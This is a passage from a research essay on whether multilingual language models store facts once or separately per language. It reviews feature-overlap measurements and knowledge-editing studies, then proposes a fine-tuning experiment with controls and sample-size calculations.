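The number of active features also varied greatly between languages, averaging about 645 per token in Irish, 143 in English and 90 in Gujarati. The overlap between two sets can't exceed the size of the smaller divided by the size of the larger. At those averages, overlap could not exceed 0.63 between Gujarati and English tokens, or 0.14 between Gujarati and Irish tokens, even if every Gujarati feature were shared. A low overlap may therefore come from a difference in how many features are active rather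 than from separate representations of the same concepts.

The text used to train the dictionary can bias the result in either direction. Brinkmann and colleagues used mostly English text, so their dictionaries may lack features for things that occur only in other languages. Such gaps would make shared features look more common than they are. The researchers did check that the dictionaries could also reproduce activity on other languages. Cohere Labs left six African languages out of the training text and says its dictionaries can't represent them.

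Dictionaries also differ in how much of a model's activity they reproduce. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the ones Qian and Scherrer used scored 0.90 to 0.96 for Gemma, 0.45 to 0.73 for Qwen and 0.26 to 0.55 for Llama. Overlap is measured only on the activity a dictionary captures, so a difference in overlap between Gemma and Llama could come from the activity their dictionaries miss.

These choices especially affect comparisons between models of different sizes, because there is no obviously fair way to set the size of each model's dictionary. In the first Serbian study, Karne used 65,536 features for every model. Those features have to cover much more in the largest model, which could make them broader and raise its overlap. Bogdanov and Huang used a larger dictionary for the larger Qwen model, which could have the opposite effect. Karne found that sharing increased with size, and Bogdanov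 and Huang did not, as we would expect if the dictionaries were partly responsible.

Changing the dictionary can have an effect as large as the difference Anthropic reported. At layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, the second dictionary raised the shared proportion from 18% to 45% without any change to the model. This case is extreme because Bogdanov and Huang designed that dictionary to find similarities between languages. But it means "more than twice the proportion" is not large enough by itself to rule out a difference between dictionaries as the cause.

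Anthropic found that the gap between its models was widest for language pairs that included Chinese. This is harder to explain by dictionary size alone, which should affect English and French too. The pattern could still arise if the smaller model's dictionary represented Chinese poorly. Anthropic could test this by measuring both models with several dictionaries, matched for how well they reproduce activity in each language, and checking whether the larger model shares more features across languages in every case.

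## Whether consistent answers reveal shared storage

If a model stores a fact once for all languages, changing it through English should also change the answer in French. If the model has a separate French copy, the French answer should stay the same. With an open model, researchers can make the change and compare its effects with how consistently the model answered across languages beforehand.

### Editing a fact in one language

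Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, did this with about 35,000 facts in 13 languages and seven scripts. For each type of fact, such as a person's city of birth, they prepared three wordings of an unfinished sentence in every language for the model to complete.

They first recorded which facts a model knew in each language. For each language, they then took 500 of the known facts and edited the model to give a false answer, such as the wrong city for Alan Turing's birthplace. Finally, they asked about the edited facts in all 13 languages and checked where the false answer appeared. This gives two figures for any pair of languages. Consistency is the conditional probability used earlier, the share of the facts known in A that the model also knows in B. Sharing is the equivalent for edits:

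sharing(A, B) = edits in A that also produce the false answer in B / edits that succeed in A

Suppose a model knows 100 facts in English and 60 of them in French. Its consistency is 60%. Researchers then edit the model to give false answers about all 100 facts in English, and 90 of the edits succeed. If 27 of those 90 false answers also appear in French, sharing is 30%. For each model, Ifergan and colleagues also calculated the average number of languages in which it knew a fact and the average number in which a false answer appeared after an edit in one of them.

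They tested models with 7 billion parameters: the multilingual BLOOM, the Chinese–English Qwen, the mainly English Llama 2 and Mistral, and versions of the last two with extra training in Chinese or Hebrew.

They used three editing methods. The first, ROME, treats one layer of the model as a memory in which the representation of a subject (the key) retrieves information about it (the value). ROME changes the layer's weights so that the key for "Alan Turing" retrieves a value that leads to the false answer. MEMIT works the same way but spreads the change over several layers. The third method, ordinary fine-tuning on a single example, changes all the middle layers. The main results come from MEMIT, and results from the different methods correlated at 0.87.

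### Consistency without sharing

On average, four of the models gave correct answers for 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% per language across all 13. So when a model got a fact right in at least one language, it got it right in an average of about 3.6 languages (13 × 11.8/42.5).

In every model, average consistency was higher than average sharing. Ifergan and colleagues include facts the model doesn't know in any language when they average consistency, which lowers that average. They average sharing only over facts the model knew in the language of the edit. The real gap is therefore probably wider than the difference between the two averages.

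The gap between consistency and sharing was clearest for languages with different scripts. In BLOOM, consistency across scripts averaged 36% and sharing averaged 8.4%. Even if the edits spread only to facts that BLOOM knew in both languages, they would have reached just 23% of those facts (8.4/36). For Mistral, the equivalent figure between languages with the same script is 69% (37.6/54.7).

Consistency and sharing sometimes followed opposite patterns. The models were more consistent between Cyrillic and Latin-script languages than among the Cyrillic languages (Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian), but edits spread more easily among the Cyrillic ones. Most of the models were also fairly consistent across Chinese, Japanese, Hebrew and Arabic but showed little sign of sharing.

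A model that stores a separate copy of each fact for each language could also produce this result, because some facts are easier than others. If it knows only a few facts in Japanese and a few in Arabic, they are probably the most famous ones or the easiest to guess, so they will often be the same facts.

Extra training in a language can also add knowledge without connecting it to the model's existing knowledge. Mistral's accuracy in Hebrew rose to 18% after the additional Hebrew training, but only 6% of the edits made in English produced the false answer in Hebrew.

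### Edits that miss other wordings

An edit can fail to carry over to French for reasons unrelated to language, since many of the edits did not even carry over to a different wording in the same language. The table shows how often Mistral gave the false answer after an edit in English. The "relative" columns give each figure divided by the one for English paraphrases.

| Language of the question | ROME | ROME, relative | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, relative |
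|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (paraphrases) | 66% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| French | 42% | 64% | 15% | 50% |
| Russian | 10% | 15% | 4% | 13% |
| Chinese | 1% | 2% | 1% | 3% |

Sharing between English and French looks much more common in the relative figures than in the raw ones. The relative figures for Chinese are hardly higher than the raw ones, so missed wordings can't explain the gap between scripts. The two methods also give similar relative figures, although ROME's raw figures are mostly more than twice the other method's. The correlation of 0.87 therefore shows that the methods give similar rankings of which languages share more, but not that they give similar amounts of sharing.

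Some edits may have affected more than the intended fact. Ifergan and colleagues report that, on average, models still answered more than 70% of unrelated questions correctly after an edit, which does not rule out side effects. False answers also spread more easily for facts with few possible answers, such as continents and musical instruments. An edit that made "Africa" a more likely answer to any question about continents would look like shared storage.

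### Edits from English in BLOOM

In the smaller editing experiment by Qi and colleagues, consistency did predict where an edit would spread. They used ROME to insert six false facts into BLOOM-3B in English, then compared the model's scores for the true and false answers in four other languages. Spanish and Vietnamese had high RankC scores with English (52 and 49), while Hungarian and Greek had low ones (26 and 24).

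For three of the facts, the table gives the false answer's share of the two scores after the edit. Before the edit, that share was never above 0.07.

| Fact and false answer | English | Spanish | Vietnamese | Hungarian | Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steve Jobs's employer: Microsoft | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| Creator of IBM Connections: Adobe | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
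| Maker of Sandy Bridge: Samsung | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The false answer overtook the true one in Spanish and Vietnamese but not in Hungarian or Greek, and the other three facts showed the same pattern. Qi and colleagues chose names with identical tokens in all five languages, so shared spelling alone can't explain why the edits spread to some languages and not others.

However, the model's ability in each language could explain this result. BLOOM's developers did not include Hungarian or Greek among its training languages, and a model that handles a language poorly will give less consistent answers in it and respond less to edits.

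This result is compatible with the larger study by Ifergan and colleagues, which found the widest gap between consistency and sharing in pairs of languages with different scripts. The only such pair that Qi and colleagues tested, English and Greek, had low consistency. They therefore did not test a pair with different scripts and high consistency, where consistency is most misleading about sharing.

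### Newer editing experiments

Two studies from 2026 repeated this kind of test on newer models and again found little transfer between distant languages. For *CLM-Bench*, Hu, Zhou and Xiao (2026) wrote 1,010 false facts about subjects familiar in China, first in Chinese and then in English. They inserted 1,000 of them at a time into four models, including Llama-3-8B.

After MEMIT edits in Chinese, Llama's answers matched the false answers 63% of the time in Chinese and 20% in English. After edits in English, they matched 75% of the time in English and 44% in Chinese. The 44% is probably close to what the model would score without any edit. With another method, PMET, the scores were about 42% to 43% in Chinese and 20% in English whichever language the researchers edited, which suggests that PMET had almost no effect. If so, MEMIT's edits barely transferred between the languages in either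 direction.

Hu and colleagues also compared how the Chinese and English edits changed the model's weights. The changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03 to 0.04, where 1 means the same direction. The researchers conclude that the model stores knowledge in separate parts of its internal space for each language.

The other measurements are less clear. At the layer analyzed, about half of the neurons most changed by the Chinese edits were also among those most changed by the English edits. Some neurons may change in almost any edit, so this overlap doesn't establish sharing, but it is hard to reconcile with complete separation. Comparing edits made from two English wordings would show how much the directions can differ within one language.

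Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, examined why edits fail to spread. They edited Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B in English and tested them in German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. For ROME, the effect at the edited layer follows a simple equation:

change for the translated question = α × change for the English question

α measures how much of the change the translated question receives, where 1 means all of it and 0 means none. At layer 20 of Llama, α averaged 0.21 for German, 0.09 for Chinese, 0.03 for Hindi and 0.02 for Urdu. The change also pointed in the wrong direction, since an edit made directly in German or Urdu would have required a change mostly unrelated to the English one.

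The results were less extreme in the models' answers. After edits with a method called AlphaEdit, the false answer was more likely than the true one for 97% of the facts in English, 90% in German and 54% to 59% in the other three languages. This measure is lenient because the false answer only has to be more likely than the true one, which may already have been the case for some facts before the edit. With ROME, the edits even appeared to work better in German (73%) than in English (51%), so these percentages are a poor guide to how many facts transferred.

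Verma and colleagues then trained Llama to represent the same fact more similarly in different languages. In Urdu, α rose to 0.52 and the success rate of ROME edits increased from 47% to 59%. In German, α rose to 0.86, but the success rate fell from 73% to 61%. Making the internal representations of the questions more similar was therefore not enough to make edits transfer reliably.

### Shared storage that editing could miss

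An edit made in English may fail to carry over to French even if the model stores the fact only once. ROME changes the weights at a chosen layer, but the model may retrieve the fact elsewhere. If the shared fact is in a later layer, the edit could supply the new answer to the English question before the model reaches that layer. The French question would produce a somewhat different key at the edited layer, so the edit would not affect it and the model would retrieve the original fact.

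Verma and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out shared representations. To check whether they had edited at a bad layer, they chose the best of seven layers separately for each of 82 facts. This reduced the mismatch in direction only slightly. But each edit still targeted a single layer, so the check doesn't rule out that the model assembles some facts over several layers.

*Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) reports that edits made with its method, LangEdit, can spread to languages in which the researchers made no edits. A low sharing score therefore partly reflects the editing method used.

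Evidence from training data suggests that facts are often poorly connected across languages. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* removed the subjects' names from the Persian training text and found only limited transfer from English. The study involved no editing, so although editing studies may underestimate sharing, that probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

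### Sharing without consistency

A model can also represent the right answer in a form shared across languages and still give a wrong answer. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, looked for such cases in Llama-2-7B and a 560-million-parameter BLOOM model. They asked about 2,619 facts and used the logit lens to track the correct answer's rank across layers, both in English and in the language of the question.

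In Llama, both versions of the correct answer began to rise in rank around layer 12. From layer 28 of 32, the English version fell while the version in the language of the question kept rising. The researchers interpret this as a late change from a common concept space to the target language.

The researchers also compared the model's internal activity for the same question in two languages. The similarity peaked at about 0.8 in the middle layers, but this could have come from the format, since every prompt ended with a version of "The answer is:". They therefore repeated the comparison with different facts of the same type, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain, and with facts of different types. Similarity began to fall around layer 9 for facts of different types and around layer 12 for different facts of the same type, but it stayed high until layer 28 for matching facts. The shared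 activity appears to represent the type of question first and then the particular answer.

When Llama answered a factual question correctly in English but incorrectly in another language, the correct answer still became more likely in the middle layers, and the wrong answer overtook it only near the last layer. For example, when Llama was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its leading candidate in the middle layers was "Ottawa" in English, but its final answer was the Chinese for "Toronto".

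Wang, Adel and colleagues tested whether the last layers caused such errors by replacing them with a linear function fitted to questions the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples per type of fact raised Llama's accuracy only to 72.3% and lowered BLOOM's.

The improvement is good evidence that some correct answers were present before the last layers. But the linear function removed only about 16% of Llama's errors and 15% of BLOOM's. The remaining errors could have arisen earlier, or the function could have been too simple to correct them. The rank curves are also averages, so they can't show how many errors followed the same pattern as the Canadian example.

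A common concept space also does not prove that the model stores the fact only once. The model could retrieve "Ottawa" from a separate Chinese association and then represent it the same way as in English. The study shows that models can share the representation of an answer across languages and still answer inconsistently. The claim that languages share this representation is weaker than the claim that they share the stored fact.

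According to von Rad and colleagues, research on model internals suggests that a model may have the knowledge to answer a question but fail either to convert the question into a shared representation or to express the answer in the right language.

### A bottleneck in the last layer

Ai, Ihsani and Kan (2025), in *Are Knowledge and Reference in Multilingual Language Models Cross-Lingually Consistent?*, took English sentences such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced only the subject with its name in another language. They then used RankC to compare the model's top answers at each layer.

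In the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, consistency with Arabic and Tamil names declined through the layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model, consistency recovered from the middle layers onward but hit a bottleneck in the last layer. The larger model's representations of the two sentences became more similar up to the middle of the model, but this did not guarantee consistent final answers. The researchers suggest that similar representations may be necessary for consistency but not sufficient.

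This bottleneck is in roughly the same place as the one in *Lost in Multilinguality*, but it can't have quite the same cause, because the rest of the sentence remained in English and the model didn't need to translate its answer. An Arabic name may have prompted it to begin an answer in Arabic, or small changes in the last layer may have reordered several plausible English words. RankC would count either as inconsistency.

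Ai and colleagues also copied the activity of selected neurons from the English sentence into the mixed one. This made the 1-billion-parameter Llama more consistent, but not the 8-billion-parameter version. Those neurons may matter less in the larger model, or that model may have other ways of reaching the same answer.

### Larger models

No editing experiment of this kind seems to have used a model with more than 8 billion parameters. The 2026 results show that transfer of edits remains weak in newer models of about the same size as those Ifergan and colleagues tested, but they don't show how much a much larger model shares across languages. Gaber and colleagues found that invented facts transferred somewhat better in larger models, which suggests that larger models may share more.

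Consistency is also harder to interpret in larger models, because they get more answers right. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* points out that a perfectly accurate model is necessarily consistent. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly in both French and Chinese must give matching answers to at least 90% of the questions, however it stores the facts. To compare two methods of improving consistency, the researchers therefore sort answer pairs into three groups: both right, both wrong, and right in only one language.

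Errors in converting an answer to the output language in the final layers may become less important as models get better at writing in each language. Gemini 2.0 Flash could already express nearly all the *ECLeKTic* answers in the language of the question when the prompt included the source article. A fact in the prompt may be easier to express than one the model only partly recalls, but most of this model's failures seem to arise before the final layers.

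## A test that could separate the explanations

Researchers can't edit a single fact inside a closed model, but some providers let them teach it one through fine-tuning. The study proposed here, which no one seems to have run, would use a larger and a smaller model from one family, because Anthropic's claim compares two sizes. Both models would learn the same invented facts in French, then answer questions about them in French, English, Indonesian and Chinese.

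The main result would be transfer from French to Chinese, because Anthropic found an especially large difference between its models for this pair, the two languages have different scripts, and neither is English. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet but is unrelated to French, so including it helps separate the effect of a shared script from the effect of a shared language family.

### Closed models available in late 2026

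Claude 3.5 Haiku is not a practical choice because Anthropic retired it from its platforms in February 2026. Cloud companies can keep Claude models running longer. According to Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)*, the older Claude 3 Haiku was due to stay available to existing customers until August 23, 2026, four months after Anthropic's cutoff. But Microsoft's June 2026 list of Claude models did not include 3.5 Haiku, and a limited search found no current offer to fine-tune any Claude model.

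OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are the best-matched pair. Both date from April 14, 2025, and OpenAI's fine-tuning guide uses them as examples of a larger and a smaller model. But OpenAI stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and in July it excluded organizations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start training jobs until January 6, 2027, but OpenAI will shut down both models, including fine-tuned versions, on January 14. As of June, Microsoft, which hosts the same models, planned to let existing customers train them until at least April 14, 2027, and use the fine-tuned models until October 14, 2027.

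A team without such an account could use Gemini 3.5 Flash and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list fine-tuning for both as a preview feature, with training limited to one American and one European region. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* gives May 19, 2027, as the earliest retirement date for the larger model. But the two models come from different generations, so a difference caused by newer training data or methods could look like an effect of size.

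### The invented facts

Each fact would concern a different invented subject with a name made of ordinary words. For example, one fact might be that a blacksmith founded an inn called the Sleepy Frog. Translators can render such a name by its meaning ("frog" is "grenouille" in French, "katak" in Indonesian and 青蛙 in Chinese), so the model can't match the names by spelling or sound. An invented surname would be less suitable, because its Chinese form would normally imitate the French pronunciation. The answers would also be ordinary words that differ between the languages ("forgeron" and 铁匠 for "blacksmith"), and the facts would contain no dates or numerals.

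Researchers would randomly split the facts in half and train two copies of each model, one on each half. They could then test each copy on facts it had learned and on similar facts it had not.

The training examples would give each fact in five French wordings, and the test questions would use new wordings. With 200 facts, each copy would train on 1,000 examples, more than the minimum of 100 to 500 that Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends. Researchers would train each copy until it answered about 95% of the reworded French questions correctly, and analyze only facts that both sizes of model had learned. The larger model may need fewer epochs to reach that level. OpenAI saves usable checkpoints only from a job's last three epochs, so researchers may have to run jobs of several lengths to find checkpoints with similar accuracy.

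### Controls

| Control | Rival explanation or error it addresses |
|---|---|
| Invent the facts and teach them only in French | Separate copies learned from text in each language |
| Ask each copy about the half it did not learn | Guessing and response bias |
| Supply those unlearned facts in the prompt, in French, and ask in the test language | Poor understanding of the test language |
| Ask reworded questions in French | Memorized wording |
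| Use names and answers without common spellings | Transfer through names, spelling or script |
| Switch reasoning off | Translation in written reasoning |
| Have people check every translation | Failures caused by faulty questions |
| Use the same facts for both sizes of model | Differences in item difficulty |

Because the facts are invented, popular misconceptions can't produce the right answer, and the test needs no correction for errors that different models share.

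The prompt should contain ten facts of the same type, not one. If it contained only the fact about the Sleepy Frog, the model could translate "forgeron" without understanding the question.

Translation mistakes can still look like failures of transfer. Suppose a translator used the Chinese word for "toad" instead of "frog". A model with ten facts in the prompt could still work out which inn the question meant, because no other name would be close, but a model relying on memory might not. Wang and colleagues checked their machine translations by translating them back and comparing the results with the English originals, but this check might miss an unnatural or ambiguous question. Two people who read both French and the test language should check every question before the models answer it.

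#### Hidden reasoning

GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini have no hidden reasoning stage. OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended replacing some older models with GPT-4.1 for tasks that need speed and no reasoning. Researchers would therefore only have to prevent translation in the visible reply, which they could do by asking for just the answer and limiting its length.

Google's *Gemini 3.5 Flash 最新消息*, a Chinese-language guide to the model's new features, lists a "minimal" thinking level for both Gemini models but warns that this does not guarantee that reasoning is off. Flash-Lite defaults to minimal and 3.5 Flash to medium. If researchers left these defaults unchanged, the larger model would have more opportunity to translate the question, and they could mistake the resulting difference for an effect of size. Google Cloud advises customers to turn reasoning off or use the lowest setting for fine-tuned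 models, which learn to answer without it. Even then, a Gemini result would rule out written translation less firmly than a GPT-4.1 result.

#### Random variation and answer probabilities

Researchers can no longer always make a model's repeated answers more consistent by lowering its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* tells developers to remove the setting from their requests, and Anthropic dropped it from the October 2026 version of its interface. So researchers should ask each question ten times and average the results into one score per fact.

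The probability of each answer would be a more sensitive measure. Training in French might make "blacksmith" much more likely in Chinese without making it the model's first choice. A limited search of the providers' documentation did not show which of these models return answer probabilities, so the main result should not depend on them.

The fine-tuning services may offer a partial substitute. Customers can upload a validation file, which the service uses to measure the model and not to train it. OpenAI reports the model's loss on this file at each checkpoint. Loss is normally the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives each correct token. The value in OpenAI's example, 0.134, corresponds to a probability of about 87% per token:

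e^(−0.134) ≈ 0.87

If the validation file contained the Chinese versions of the taught facts, a falling loss would suggest that French training was making the Chinese answers more likely. The loss could also fall because the model was learning to give short answers. To check, researchers would repeat the training with Chinese versions of untaught facts in the validation file and compare the two losses. Because the loss is an average over the whole file, it could not show which facts had transferred.

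### Correcting for understanding of the test language

A larger model may answer more questions correctly in Chinese simply because it is better at Chinese. The study would correct for this by estimating the share of learned facts that each model reaches, as in the Zulu example, but also subtracting successful guesses:

share reached = (T − G) / (C − G)

T is accuracy on the taught facts, G is accuracy on the untaught facts, and C is accuracy when the prompt supplies the fact in French. The formula assumes that a model expresses a fact it reaches as well as one in the prompt, and guesses when it can't reach the fact. These figures are invented:

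| French to Chinese | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Taught facts (T) | 30% | 40% |
| Facts supplied in the prompt (C) | 75% | 90% |
| Untaught facts (G) | 2% | 2% |
| Share reached | 38% | 43% |

The larger model's 10-point advantage falls to about 5 points after correction. The rest comes from its better understanding of Chinese.

The study's result would be the larger model's corrected share minus the smaller one's. The correction could still distort this difference if one model had more trouble than the other expressing facts from memory rather than from the prompt.

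### How many facts the study needs

The number of facts determines how small a difference the study can detect. Suppose 30% of the facts transfer in the smaller model and 40% in the larger. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). For a simple comparison of two percentages, these choices give:

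facts per model = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

= 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 353

The study would therefore need about 350 independent facts per model. By the same calculation, a study with 100 facts could detect a gap of about 19 points, such as 30% compared with 49%, but would probably miss a 10-point difference.

The correction adds some uncertainty because C is also an estimate. If both models had a C of 80% and guessing were negligible, shares of 30% and 40% would become 37.5% and 50%, and researchers would need about 400 facts to tell them apart. Using the same facts for both models could reduce this number if the same facts tend to transfer in both, but researchers can't know beforehand by how much. They should aim for at least 400 facts after excluding any that either model fails to learn.

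Smaller effects would take many more facts to detect. In the invented example where the larger model also understood Chinese better, the corrected gain was only about 5 points, and detecting it with 80% power would take roughly 2,700 facts.

Researchers can't replace these facts with repeated questions about a smaller set. If a model has not connected the Sleepy Frog to a blacksmith in Chinese, it will probably fail all ten questions about that inn, including reworded ones. The ten answers therefore provide little more information than one. A standard approximation is:

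effective number of facts = (facts × questions per fact) / [1 + (questions per fact − 1) × r]

Here r is the correlation between answers about the same fact. With 100 facts, ten questions about each and a correlation of 0.8, the 1,000 answers give about as much information as answers about 122 independent facts. Asking more questions about the same 100 facts could not raise that number above 125. Asking about the same fact in several languages creates a similar problem, because a memorable fact may transfer more easily to all of them.

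Facts from one training run are not fully independent either, since an unusually good or bad run can affect the results for all of them. Researchers should repeat the training at least three times and include the variation between runs in the uncertainty of the result. If the runs varied a lot, testing more facts would not make up for having too few runs.

The number of requests looks manageable. Wang and colleagues chose 100 facts to balance cost and reliability, but their design required about 635,800 requests, roughly three-quarters of them for the tests of conflicting facts. Testing 400 facts in four languages, with ten attempts at each of the taught, untaught and prompted questions, would take 96,000 requests across the two model sizes, and three complete repetitions would take 288,000. Writing the facts and checking their translations by hand may cost more than the requests.

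### Results that would count for and against sharing

Researchers should publish their criteria before training the models, so they can't choose the most favorable language or measure afterward. The 95% interval in these criteria is the range of values reasonably compatible with the data.

| Result from French to Chinese, after correction | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The whole interval for the larger model's gain is above zero | For shared concepts that become more accessible with size, though an English pivot predicts the same |
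| Both models transfer many facts, and the whole interval for the gain is below 10 points | For sharing or a pivot in both models, but against a large increase with size |
| Both models reach fewer than 10% of the facts, despite understanding the questions | Against shared access to newly learned facts, and for separate copies |
| The interval for the gain includes both zero and 10 points | Undecided |

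With 400 facts, the interval would extend about 9 points either way if differences between training runs were small. An observed gain of zero would then narrowly rule out a 10-point gain.

If the larger model had a clear gain in Indonesian but not in Chinese, and the difference between the two gains was larger than chance would explain, Indonesian's Latin script would be a likely cause of the difference. A gain that disappeared after correction would be evidence of better language ability rather than more sharing.

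### What a clear result would leave undecided

As with the earlier tests, even a large gain from French to Chinese could not rule out an English pivot, because the larger model might simply be better at converting to and from English.

Researchers could add some facts that depend on a distinction English often omits. For example, Chinese and Indonesian have separate everyday words for older and younger siblings. If a model learned in Chinese that a miller's younger brother founded an inn, and internally reduced this to the English word "brother", it might choose the wrong sibling when asked in Indonesian. But English can express the distinction as "younger brother", so a correct answer would weaken only the simplest version of the pivot account.

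The result might also be specific to fine-tuning, particularly adapter tuning, which according to Google Cloud changes only a relatively small subset of a model's parameters. Google lets customers choose the adapter size, so researchers could repeat the study with a different size. If the larger model's advantage then disappeared, the training method would be a plausible cause of the original result.

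The share of facts reached also does not measure the proportion of features shared. A model might need only a few shared features to connect "grenouille" with 青蛙, even if most of its other features were specific to one language. The two models could also differ in training data or methods, not just size, even if they belong to the same generation.

Researchers with access to a model's internal activity could test this more directly. They could suppress the features that respond mainly to English while the model answers a Chinese question about a fact it was taught in French. If the model still answered correctly, but failed when they suppressed features active in both French and Chinese, a shared representation would be more likely than an English pivot. They would also have to suppress an equal number of unrelated features, to check that the model did not fail merely because the intervention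 damaged it.

Researchers could try both halves of this study on Gemma 3, whose weights and feature dictionaries are public. They could measure whether facts that transfer share more features between French and Chinese than facts that don't, and whether transfer and feature overlap both increase with model size. Only Anthropic could make that comparison for the models in the original claim. It could teach the invented facts to its preserved copy of Claude 3.5 Haiku and to the smaller model, then examine their features while they answer.
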